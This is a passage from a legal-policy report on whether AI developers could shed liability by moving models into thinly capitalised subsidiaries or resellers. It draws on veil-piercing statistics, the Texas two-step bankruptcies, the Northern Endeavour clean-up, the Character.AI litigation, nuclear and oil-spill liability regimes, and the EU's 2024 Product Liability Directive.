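Settlement affects win rates because people don't settle at random. Priest and Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides tend to settle when both can see who would win, which leaves the close cases for judges. Claimants would then win about half the time whether the law was generous or strict. Thompson's 40% and Oh's 49% are close enough to that prediction that they may reflect which cases settled more than how strict the law is, although Clermont and Eisenberg dispute that win rates should generally approach 50%.

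The Texas Supreme Court made piercing easier in 1986, and the legislature tightened the rules for contract claims in 1989. In Oh's data, the success rate was 39% before the first change, 60% between the two, and 40% after the second. So changes in the law can affect the rate, at least before people adjust to them, but the 60% comes from only 15 decisions.

Settlements can make success rates in court misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 contract creditors and 1,000 accident victims could each ask a court to pierce the veil. In each group, 100 claims are strong, 200 are uncertain and 700 are weak. Most people with weak claims give up, and half of the uncertain claims settle. The only difference is that owners settle half of the strong contract claims but 90% of the strong tort claims, perhaps because they fear the publicity.

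| Claims | Number in each group | Chance of winning | Contract claims judged | Contract claims won | Tort claims judged | Tort claims won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90% | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Weak | 700 | 5% | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22.5% | 190 | 97 | 150 | 61 |

The judges treated contract claimants and accident victims alike, and would have allowed 22.5% of claims if everyone had gone to trial. A researcher who counted the judgments would find success rates about twice as high, at 51% for contract and 41% for tort, and might wrongly conclude that judges were harder on accident victims.

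The example also shows how early rulings affect the success rate. Suppose 200 of the accident victims with weak claims had sued instead of giving up, and judges had dismissed their cases at the start. Counting these dismissals would lower a study's reported success rate from 41% to 17%.

Eisenberg and Lanvers found that tort cases settled more often than contract cases in two federal districts. This fits the example, but they studied tort and contract cases in general, and a higher settlement rate doesn't by itself show that the strongest claims are the ones that settle.

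### The reasons courts give

Seller's victims would probably argue that it was undercapitalised. In Thompson's data, courts mentioned undercapitalisation in only 120 cases, but they pierced the veil in 88 of those, or 73%. Claimants won nine of the 12 tort cases in which courts mentioned it.

The 73% figure may overstate a thinly capitalised company's chance of losing its protection. A judge who pierces the veil has good reason to mention that the company had no money, while a judge who doesn't may leave it out. Oh tried to reduce this problem by recording only the reasons that seemed to decide each case, though those reasons still came from what judges chose to write. Courts pierced the veil in about 62% of the cases where thin capital was such a reason, and in about 70% where the owner had drained the company's funds.

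Macey and Mitts (2014) used computers to examine which language in court opinions went with which outcome. They classified a random sample of opinions themselves and used it to predict how to classify the rest. They argue that courts really pierce the veil for three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to deal with misrepresentation to creditors, and to keep bankruptcies orderly. A claim by an AI accident victim whom nobody had deceived would not fit easily under any of these, but a regulator's action to enforce an AI law might fit the first.

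*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) also found that a few kinds of misconduct explain most successful claims. It examined more than 300 decisions from almost four years, all of which had upheld the claim, so it gives no success rate. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken out the company's assets. This suggests that Parent could avoid the most common grounds for piercing by being honest about Seller's finances and not improperly taking its assets. Nobody has counted the parents that behave this way and never face a claim, so how much safer this would make Parent is unknown.

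### What the counts mean for Parent and Seller

These rates don't measure how likely Parent's structure would be to fail. They cover disputes that people thought worth taking to court and didn't settle, mostly about contracts and often involving small companies with one or two owners. Hardly any resemble a €2 billion accident at a subsidiary with €50 million. Parent's lawyers would also have designed Seller with the earlier decisions in mind, which should make a claim harder to win than average.

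Rates for a single state are closer to Parent's situation but are based on fewer cases. Oh found that claims against corporate parents succeeded 52% of the time under California law and 21% under Delaware law. Under New York law, they succeeded 46% of the time in federal courts but only 26% in the state's own courts, which apply a somewhat stricter test. Parent can choose where to incorporate Seller, and a victim may be able to choose where to sue, but courts disagree about whether the law of the state of incorporation must govern a piercing claim.

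Parent would save money even if a court might pierce the veil. Suppose, for illustration, that victims had a 20% chance of making Parent pay. After an accident, the group would expect to lose Seller's €50 million plus a fifth of the remaining €1.95 billion, or €440 million. In the earlier version of Shavell's model, it would spend about €8 million on care, and the probability of an accident would be 2.3%. With a 40% chance of piercing, it would spend €14 million and the probability would be 1.2%. Both probabilities are well below the 5% that results if Seller's limited liability is certain to hold, but above the 0.5% that results if Parent must always pay. A regulator therefore can't count on veil piercing to restore the incentive to be careful, even if courts pierce the veil as often as the higher counts suggest.

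Government bodies have succeeded more often than private claimants when asking courts to pierce the veil. In Thompson's data, they won 58% of the time, compared with 42% for creditors. Many were enforcing statutes whose purpose the corporate structure would have defeated. A state attorney general seeking penalties from Parent that Seller couldn't pay would probably make the same argument. But public bodies can choose to bring only their best cases, which may explain part of their higher success rate.

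Oh's count also leaves out cases in which the owner was liable for its own conduct, which may be the greater threat to Parent.

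## Case histories of liabilities moved to weaker companies

Companies outside AI have already moved large liabilities to weaker companies, and some of the resulting disputes are well documented. These cases show how such a move works and who ends up paying, but not how often companies try it, because people mostly write about the failures. For example, Watters (2026), in *When the worst-case scenario unfolds*, introduces eight chapters of case studies about old oil and gas sites whose owners defaulted on the clean-up. Without knowing how many such sites were sold to weaker companies in total, we can't tell whether these defaults are common.

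### The Texas two-step

Parent would set up Seller before anything went wrong. A company that already faces thousands of injury claims can instead use the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company divide itself and choose how to split its assets and debts among the new companies. The company first puts the injury claims in one new company and the valuable business in another, then puts the one with the claims into bankruptcy.

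Bankruptcy law then automatically stops most lawsuits against the bankrupt company. According to the law firm Steptoe, which calls the bankrupt company BadCo and the other one GoodCo, BadCo next asks the court to stop lawsuits against GoodCo too, and courts have historically agreed. GoodCo keeps operating while the claimants negotiate with BadCo. The claimants may be able to challenge the division as a fraudulent transfer, meaning one that unfairly put assets out of creditors' reach, but such a lawsuit can take years.

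Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, was the first to try this, in 2017. A press release from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office, *Whitehouse, Hawley, Durbin, Sykes, Gooden Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to End ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2026), describes how the company "moved" to Texas for less than five hours, shifted its asbestos liabilities to a new company called Bestwall and put Bestwall into bankruptcy. People with asbestos claims asked the courts to dismiss the bankruptcy, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal on 1 June 2026, nearly nine years after the bankruptcy began, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

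Neither court approved the two-step itself. Bestwall's own lawyers pointed out that the Fourth Circuit had expressly declined to judge it, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Asked to Review Bestwall's Texas Two-Step*. But a company can gain a lot from delay alone. Suppose Parent owed €2 billion for an accident and could delay payment for nine years. If it earned 5% a year on its money and the claims earned no interest, it would need to set aside only about €1.29 billion today, saving roughly €710 million even if every claim succeeded.

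### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc products had caused cancer. In October 2021 it divided the subsidiary responsible for those products. One of the new companies, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and some funding arrangements but no operating assets, as Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023) describes. LTL filed for bankruptcy and asked the court to shield J&J as well.

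Unlike Seller, LTL could pay, because J&J had agreed to fund it with up to $61.5 billion (Reorg, 2023). LTL's lawyer told the court that $2 billion was more than LTL could reasonably owe. A committee of claimants asked the bankruptcy judge to dismiss the case. The judge refused, reasoning that bankruptcy would compensate people more promptly and fairly than ordinary lawsuits.

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that decision in *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023). It held that only companies in financial distress may use this kind of bankruptcy, and that LTL was "highly solvent". It left open whether a two-step could be legitimate if the new company were in real distress.

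Under this ruling, a parent that promises generous funding can leave the new company too financially sound for bankruptcy, but promising less gives claimants a better argument that the division was a fraudulent transfer. J&J promised less when LTL filed again in April 2023, but the bankruptcy judge dismissed that case too.

For its third attempt, J&J created a Texas company called Red River Talc to carry out a $9 billion settlement of about 90,000 claims, according to The Texas Lawbook. J&J asked the claimants to vote on the plan before Red River filed for bankruptcy, and wanted 75% to accept. On 31 March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan and dismissed the case. One reason, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025), was that the plan would have ended claims against companies that weren't bankrupt,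 even for people who hadn't agreed to this. The Supreme Court had prohibited such terms in 2024, and Lopez refused to make an exception for a plan that supposedly paid everyone in full.

Lopez also criticised the vote because J&J had given thousands of people an "unreasonably short voting time", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. J&J insisted that an overwhelming majority supported the plan but decided not to appeal, according to BioSpace's *J&J Pulls $7B Commitment as Court Swats Final Talc Settlement Plan*.

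J&J therefore still had to face the claims, whereas Georgia-Pacific had used much the same manoeuvre to keep its claimants waiting for almost nine years. Much of the difference comes from where the cases were heard. The Third Circuit requires a company filing for bankruptcy to be in financial distress. In the Fourth Circuit, claimants who want a case dismissed must show both that the bankruptcy is futile and that the company filed in bad faith. LTL had first filed in North Carolina, which is in the Fourth Circuit, as Bestwall did, but a judge there sent its case to New Jersey, which is in the Third.

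### The bill in Congress

The bill that Whitehouse and four colleagues reintroduced on 21 April 2026 would make the rules more uniform. Courts would have to presume bad faith if a bankruptcy appeared to be a Texas two-step. They also could not stop lawsuits against a bankrupt company's affiliates if the company had taken part in a two-step within the previous four years. *‘Texas Two-Step’ Bankruptcy Tactic Targeted Again by Lawmakers* (Serrano-Román, 2026) notes that lawmakers proposed a similar bill in 2024.

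The bill would do little about a company like Seller, which Parent set up in advance without dividing an existing company. The 2024 version also covered companies that had transferred substantial assets to an affiliate in the previous four years, which might include Seller if Parent had stripped it of assets. Even then, dismissing Seller's bankruptcy would only let the victims go on suing, and they would still need a legal ground for holding Parent liable.

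A division could also complicate the AI laws of California and New York, which place their duties on the person that trained the model. J&J's old subsidiary ceased to exist when it divided. If Parent did the same, neither of the new companies would literally have trained anything. Parent might try to assign its safety duties to the weaker new company, since Texas law lets a dividing company decide who takes over its obligations. A court would probably resist, because that company would have no model to test or monitor, but this is untested.

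### The Northern Endeavour

The *Northern Endeavour* was a 274-metre vessel that extracted and stored oil from two fields in the Timor Sea, about 550 km from Darwin. Its sale resembles restructuring C, except that the seller actually left. Walker (2020) investigated the events for the Australian government in *Review of the Circumstances that led to the Administration*.

By 2015, production had fallen to about 2% of its peak. Woodside, the large Australian company that ran the vessel, planned to stop production in late 2016, plug the wells and remove the equipment. It estimated that it was likely to recover another 0.8 million barrels from the fields, about half of what they had produced in the previous year.

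The buyer, Northern Oil & Gas Australia (NOGA), disagreed and hoped to drill a new well. NOGA had one director, no offshore experience and no other business, and it was less than seven weeks old when it signed the deal in September 2015. Woodside gave it A$24 million in financial assistance, according to Watters, and NOGA's group took on the whole cost of the eventual clean-up. Woodside told Walker that buyers in such deals typically promise to reimburse the seller for these costs, but NOGA never had enough capital to keep such a promise.

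NOGA bought a company called Talisman, which already shared the licence with Woodside, and Talisman then bought Woodside's share and the vessel. The offshore licensing agency doubted that it had the power to assess the finances of a company that already held the licence. Walker concluded that the new owner had escaped adequate scrutiny. A developer could do something similar by selling its shares in Seller. The named provider would stay the same, even if its new owner could not support it.

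NOGA then made the vessel harder to run safely by hiring an unrelated contractor as operator, an arrangement that only one other offshore facility in Australia had. The contractor owed the safety duties, but NOGA's group controlled the maintenance budget. The contractor told Walker that it routinely received much less money than the work required, while NOGA said that the contractor "massively overcharged". NOGA's side apparently never received some of the regulator's findings against the contractor.

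The offshore safety regulator had concerns from the beginning, and in July 2019 it stopped production, largely because of corrosion. NOGA lost its only income, and because its credit depended on how much oil was in the tanks, it soon ran out of money for repairs. It went into administration in September, after four years without a profit, and into liquidation in February 2020. Its group had counted on the vessel's value to help pay for the clean-up, but had also mortgaged the vessel to a lender.

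The government then had to take over. *Northern Endeavour cleanup cost set to exceed $2b* (Milne, 2026) reported that the government had spent A$1.5 billion on the first of three phases by September 2026, and that some people in the industry feared a final bill above A$2.5 billion. Milne writes that Woodside sold the project to avoid a few hundred million dollars in costs. If that is right, the sale moved the clean-up to someone else and made it much more expensive. The government had to keep an ageing vessel safe for years, and its main contract for the first phase almost tripled, from A$357 million to A$1.03 billion.

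All offshore oil and gas producers are paying for this through a levy of 48 Australian cents a barrel. It raised about A$1.16 billion in its first three years, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Offshore petroleum cost recovery levy*. Chevron, Exxon and Shell had opposed paying for a site they had nothing to do with, as Offshore Engineer's *Woodside, Oil Majors, Work to Overturn $723M Timor Sea Field Decommissioning Levy* reports.

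The order to stop production may have been necessary, but it shows a weakness in what otherwise looks like the best sanction against a company that can't pay. NOGA could not afford to comply, and when it collapsed, nobody solvent was left to look after the vessel. Withdrawing an AI model would be much cheaper because there are no wells to plug. But if Reseller owned the weights and went bankrupt, someone would still have to protect them from theft, and a liquidator would normally try to sell them.

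### Calling back former owners

Walker recommended that the government consider trailing liability, under which a company stays responsible for a site's clean-up after selling its share. Parliament then changed the law. The Australian Department of Industry's *Trailing liability* explains that the government can now order several kinds of people to do the work if the current owner fails:

- former licence holders
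- companies in the same group as a current or former holder while the licence was in force
- others who acted jointly with a holder, gained a significant financial benefit or could influence whether it obeyed the law

A parent can receive such an order even if its subsidiary no longer exists. A former owner may also have to remove equipment that a later owner installed. The law exempts contractors who received a market price for their work and banks that lent on ordinary commercial terms. An official overview, which Boiling Cold quotes, justified applying the law to parent companies by noting that companies can "structure transactions to divest assets and titles to limit accountability".

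The new rules cover companies that held a licence on or after 1 January 2021. Woodside left in 2016, so the rules don't apply to the sale that prompted them, and Woodside pays the levy like its competitors. Watters also criticises Australia for still having no national requirement to set aside clean-up money while a field is producing. Without that requirement, trailing liability works only if the government can find a former owner, or someone connected with it, who can still pay.

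A similar rule for AI would keep Parent liable after an outright sale to Reseller, perhaps even for changes that Reseller made to the model. Victims could then collect from Parent, and Parent would have a reason to choose its buyer carefully. But while an oil company can send a ship back to its old wells, Parent couldn't repair or withdraw a model on Reseller's servers unless the law or the contract gave it access.

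### Google and Character.AI

The AI case closest to these histories involves a large company and a startup it didn't own. In 2021, Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted to release a language model called LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Google began supplying the startup with specialised computing services in 2023. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the startup's model. Google also rehired both founders and hired several other key employees.

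This account comes from the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), which the judge had to take as true at that stage. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She alleged that the founders had formed the company to bypass Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and that the 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company". Google told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). It also said that it held only a licence and no ownership stake (TechSpot, *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*).

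In May 2025 the judge let two theories against Google go ahead, neither of which depended on ownership. The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product". This claim would have failed if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. The second theory was that Google had knowingly helped the startup distribute a defective product. Google had allegedly tailored its services to the startup's needs, and routine business services would not have been enough for this claim.

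The evidence that Google knew of a defect was weaker, consisting largely of warnings by its employees about LaMDA. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman points out that either company might have dealt with those problems later, which the judge could not consider at that stage of the case. The theory could also make developers reluctant to write down what their safety researchers find.

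In restructuring B, Parent would have a harder time avoiding liability than Google, because Parent supplies the entire model and answers every request, while Google's contribution to the app was in dispute. But the court ruled only that Google might be liable, which falls well short of a judgment against it.

Garcia's case never got that far. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with the company, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, so it is unclear how much Google agreed to pay, if anything. Google's participation suggests that the lawsuits could still harm it even though the companies were separate, but it might have settled to avoid bad publicity.

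Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company faced lawsuits but had also struggled to earn money, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy. In one lawsuit, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the company has since added safety measures.

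The outcome somewhat resembles LoPucki's prediction that companies would leave a dangerous activity where it was and move the assets out, whether or not anyone intended it. Google got the founders and a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while the startup kept its model, the app and the app's legal problems. Anyone with a claim against the startup would want to know how much of the $2.7 billion stayed in the company and how much went to its shareholders.

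The bankruptcy also leaves open who will be responsible for the product next. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its data must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states didn't formally object to a sale, but they reserved the right to. Regulators may therefore be able to use a bankruptcy court's power over a sale to impose duties on a buyer that an AI law would not cover.

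### Supply chains and licences that exclude the EU

Many AI products involve more companies than Character.AI did. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a business that builds an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, on a freely available model hosted in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, a court might divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud host and the business. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. *Garcia* suggests that a cloud host's share would depend on whether it did more than rent out standard computers.

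Some developers have also used licences to keep models out of the EU, which is the starting point for restructuring D. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images gave no rights to people domiciled in the EU or companies based there, but it let people in the EU use products that contained the models. That exception would make it hard for Meta to show it had unequivocally excluded the EU, as the Commission's later guidelines require. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models is stricter, because it leaves the EU out of the licensed territory and forbids use outside that territory.

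These licences don't show that either developer wanted a weaker company to take over its duties. A developer might exclude the EU because it is worried about privacy law or doesn't think the market is worth the legal cost.

### Whether developers have restructured to shed safety duties

None of these AI cases shows a developer restructuring to shed its legal safety duties. Garcia's allegation about the founders comes closest, but it concerned Google's internal rules. The founders left Google in 2021, before the EU, California and New York passed their AI laws.

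The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that developers aren't doing this. The AI laws are very new, and problems with a transfer can take years to surface. NOGA collapsed four years after the sale of the *Northern Endeavour*, and Walker's review came later still. A settlement like Garcia's can also end a lawsuit before the companies' private contracts become public.

Few AI developers may have restructured this way so far. The state penalties give them little reason to, and no AI accident has yet produced liabilities as large as those that led J&J and Georgia-Pacific to divide themselves. Both companies acted only after claims had been filed, so developers' behaviour before a major accident may be a poor guide to what they would do after one.

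## Laws in other fields that fix who is responsible

In some older fields, legislators decided in advance who would be responsible for an accident. In nuclear power and oil shipping, they also required the responsible company to show beforehand that it could pay.

### Nuclear power

Many countries follow either the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963 on nuclear liability. Under both, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident whether or not it was careless, and victims generally can't sue anyone else, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. A company can't hand the role of operator to a subsidiary by rewriting its contracts, because the national authority designates or recognises the operator.

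The operator of a nuclear installation must hold insurance or other financial security for its liability, which many countries cap. Under the amended Paris Convention, in force since 2022, the cap for an ordinary power reactor can't be lower than €700 million. If the operator's security falls short of that amount, the state must cover the shortfall.

American plants also belong to an industry pool under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Since 2024, each site has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's power reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about further losses.

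The pool works only if its members can pay. In 2004 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 operating plants, and that many of them were subsidiaries of large energy groups. The insurer that would collect the pool's money required these companies to provide a guarantee from a parent or other affiliate with enough assets. Price-Anderson doesn't make a parent liable merely for owning the operator, but a parent that signs such a guarantee has to pay.

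Channelling also shields suppliers. Under the treaties, the company that designed the reactor and the one that made its valves owe the victims nothing, even if their mistake caused the accident. In the United States, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and the pool pay. Reactor makers wanted this protection in the 1950s because they were unwilling to risk bankruptcy over a single plant. Channelling means victims don't have to prove whose mistake it was, and it lets insurers put all their available cover behind one policy. But it also gives designers less financial reason to make a reactor safer.

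Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accidents without limit. Yet when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, the plant's operator, Tepco, had to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for it. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and Tepco could pay it only because the government advanced the money and took control of the company. About 3,800 people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed their case in 2016 because only the operator could be liable.

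No accident on that scale has happened under the American system. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and nobody has yet had to draw on the pool.

Channelling would work badly for AI if legislators chose the wrong party. A nuclear operator controls most of what matters for safety once the plant is running, whereas an AI developer determines much of a model's behaviour during training. If a law channelled all liability to whoever runs the model, Parent would be liable in restructurings A and B because it runs the servers. But Parent could sell the weights outright to Reseller, which would then run the model and bear all the liability. Victims would lose the claim they now have against Parent for carelessness before the sale.

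### The Oil Pollution Act

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a ship's owner, its operator and any charterer that takes over the whole running of the ship are liable for a spill without proof of fault. Victims can recover from any of them, but usually not from the company whose oil was on board. An oil company can therefore avoid liability under the act by hiring an independent carrier, although the largest companies apparently did the opposite in the early 1990s.

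Ships above 300 gross tons generally need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard to use American ports. The shipowner must show that it has enough money to pay claims up to the ship's liability limit, or have an insurer, a bonding company or a guarantor, which can be its parent company, promise to pay them. Victims can sue the guarantor directly, and the guarantor can use few of the defences that an insurer normally has against its own customer. The mutual insurance associations that cover most of the world's shipping refused to give guarantees on these terms, so new specialist insurers provided them.

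The certificate covers only the liability limit, which can be far below the damage. In 1990 Congress set the limit for large tankers at $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was higher, and regulators have since raised it with inflation. The original limit for a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez* (about 95,000 gross tons) would have been $114 million, a small fraction of what that spill cost. The limit does not apply if the owner, or someone working for it, was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. A national fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, pays for losses above the limit.

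In 2004 the tanker *Athos I* struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled oil that cost about $133 million to clean up. The act limited the owner's share to about $45 million, and the fund reimbursed the other $88 million. The government and the owner then sued CITGO, the oil company that had chartered the ship and chosen the berth. In 2020 the Supreme Court held CITGO liable for the clean-up costs under the charter contract rather than the act, because CITGO had promised in the contract that the berth would be safe.

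Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the act also phased out tankers with a single hull, so it's unclear how much the certificates contributed. The largest spill since then came from a drilling rig, BP's *Deepwater Horizon*, in 2010. BP waived its $75 million limit on damages and eventually paid more than $60 billion in total, which a smaller company might not have been able to afford.

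If AI laws required a similar certificate, Seller couldn't launch a model until someone solvent had agreed to pay for the harm it caused. But if that payment were limited to €114 million, a €2 billion accident would still leave almost €1.9 billion unpaid.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Nuclear law makes one company liable and protects the rest, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes several companies liable for the same harm and lets the victim choose which to claim against. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in May 2026.

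Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, even if customers reach it only through the cloud. Under the directive's recitals, anyone who develops software should be treated as a manufacturer, including providers of AI systems under the AI Act. The recitals don't mention providers of general-purpose models, but a model's developer would probably count as a developer of software. A company that sold only weights might argue that weights are more like source code, which the recitals class as information rather than a product.

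The directive sets out an order of defendants:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too.
3. A company that stores and dispatches the product is liable only if there is no importer or representative in the EU.
4. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces.

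Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it designed or made, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the AI Act's definition of a provider combines conditions like these. If one company develops a product and another commissions it or puts its own brand on it, both are therefore manufacturers, and they are jointly and severally liable.

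The order of defendants does little to help victims when the liable companies can't pay. The directive doesn't require insurance or minimum assets. If every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, member states may choose to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without public money. A distributor also avoids liability by promptly naming another company in the EU, whether or not that company can pay, so a shop that named Seller would not be liable even if Seller had no assets left.

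### Control and modification

A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Control also extends to changes that other companies make with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an addition merely by failing to forbid it.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after launch. It loses this defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from the software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A model on Parent's servers would stay within Parent's control until Parent could no longer update it. The rule therefore comes close to making whoever has the power to keep a model safe liable for its defects.

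A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer itself. If product safety law has its own test for what counts as substantial, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

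This test does not depend on compute. Suppose a company lightly fine-tunes a model so that it helps with cyberattacks it used to refuse to help with. The company could become a manufacturer under the directive even if it stayed far below the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a provider. But if the original developer had foreseen that kind of fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the company could argue that its change was not substantial. It would be odd if a more thorough risk assessment made it easier for modifiers to avoid liability.

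A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. Someone who fits new seats in a car with bad brakes can prove this easily enough. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, so a modifier might struggle to show that any part was unaffected.

According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may also bring an old model under the new rules. The European Union explains in a recital that a product counts as newly supplied from the moment an update, or an AI system's continuous learning, substantially modifies it.

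### Restructurings A to C under the directive

In A, Seller is a manufacturer because its name is on the model, and Parent is one because it developed the model. Parent's best defence would be that Seller, not Parent, placed the model on the market. Parent would have to prove this even though it runs the model for Seller's customers on its own servers.

The Court of Justice considered a similar group under the old directive in *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur* (2006), where a French vaccine maker had supplied its wholly owned British distributor. To decide when the vaccine had entered circulation, the court told national judges to examine whether the two companies were so closely linked that the distributor was really part of the producer. Either answer would be a problem for Parent. If Parent and Seller count as one producer, Seller's launch is also Parent's launch. If they don't, Parent probably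 placed the model on the market when it supplied Seller.

In B, Reseller counts as a manufacturer because it sells the model under its own brand, alongside Parent, which has supplied the model commercially through its API. If Reseller builds the model into an app and a defect in the model makes the app defective, Parent is liable as the maker of a component. Parent can avoid that liability by proving that the app's design or Reseller's instructions caused the defect. The two companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe victims.

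Selling the weights in C changes little, because Parent developed the model and still updates it under the licence. A clean sale would help Parent more, because Parent could try to show that a defect arose after Reseller took over the model. Parent would still be liable for defects the model already had. But if the sale contract expressly authorises Reseller to modify the model, victims could argue that Reseller's changes are also within Parent's control, and a literal reading of the definition would support them.

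A developer might have a better chance of avoiding liability by giving the model away. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If another company builds such software into a product, only that company is liable. A group could have a nonprofit affiliate publish the weights and leave Reseller to sell the app. But the exclusion would be hard to claim if the rest of the group charged customers for running the same model. Parent would also have given its main product to its competitors.

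### Which losses the directive covers

Restructurings A to C would therefore mostly not protect a developer from a claim under the directive, but many victims of an AI accident couldn't bring one. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally.

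Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals causes the €2 billion of harm, including €300 million from patients' injuries. Parent could owe that €300 million under the directive. The hospitals and other businesses would have to rely on contracts, negligence or other national law for the remaining €1.7 billion, and Seller's limited liability could again restrict how much they recover.

The directive makes cases over covered harm easier to win. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, and a breach of the AI Act might qualify. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because someone else contributed to the damage. If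 a criminal exploited a defective model, Parent would still owe the patients in full.

### Transposition by the member states

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

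Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on 8 October, while Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the German law the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989 and expects that courts will have to work out when a software error leads to damages.

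Victims normally can't rely directly on a directive against a private company if their country hasn't transposed it. In countries that miss the deadline, courts will have to interpret the old national law as closely to the directive as its wording allows. Parent could therefore face different rules in Germany and Spain for the same accident, although the directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

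National laws will still differ after every country has one. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence could be important for makers of AI models. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

The European Commission had also proposed rules to help victims of AI prove negligence, but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing AI liability rules back.

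### Splitting a service under the Digital Markets Act

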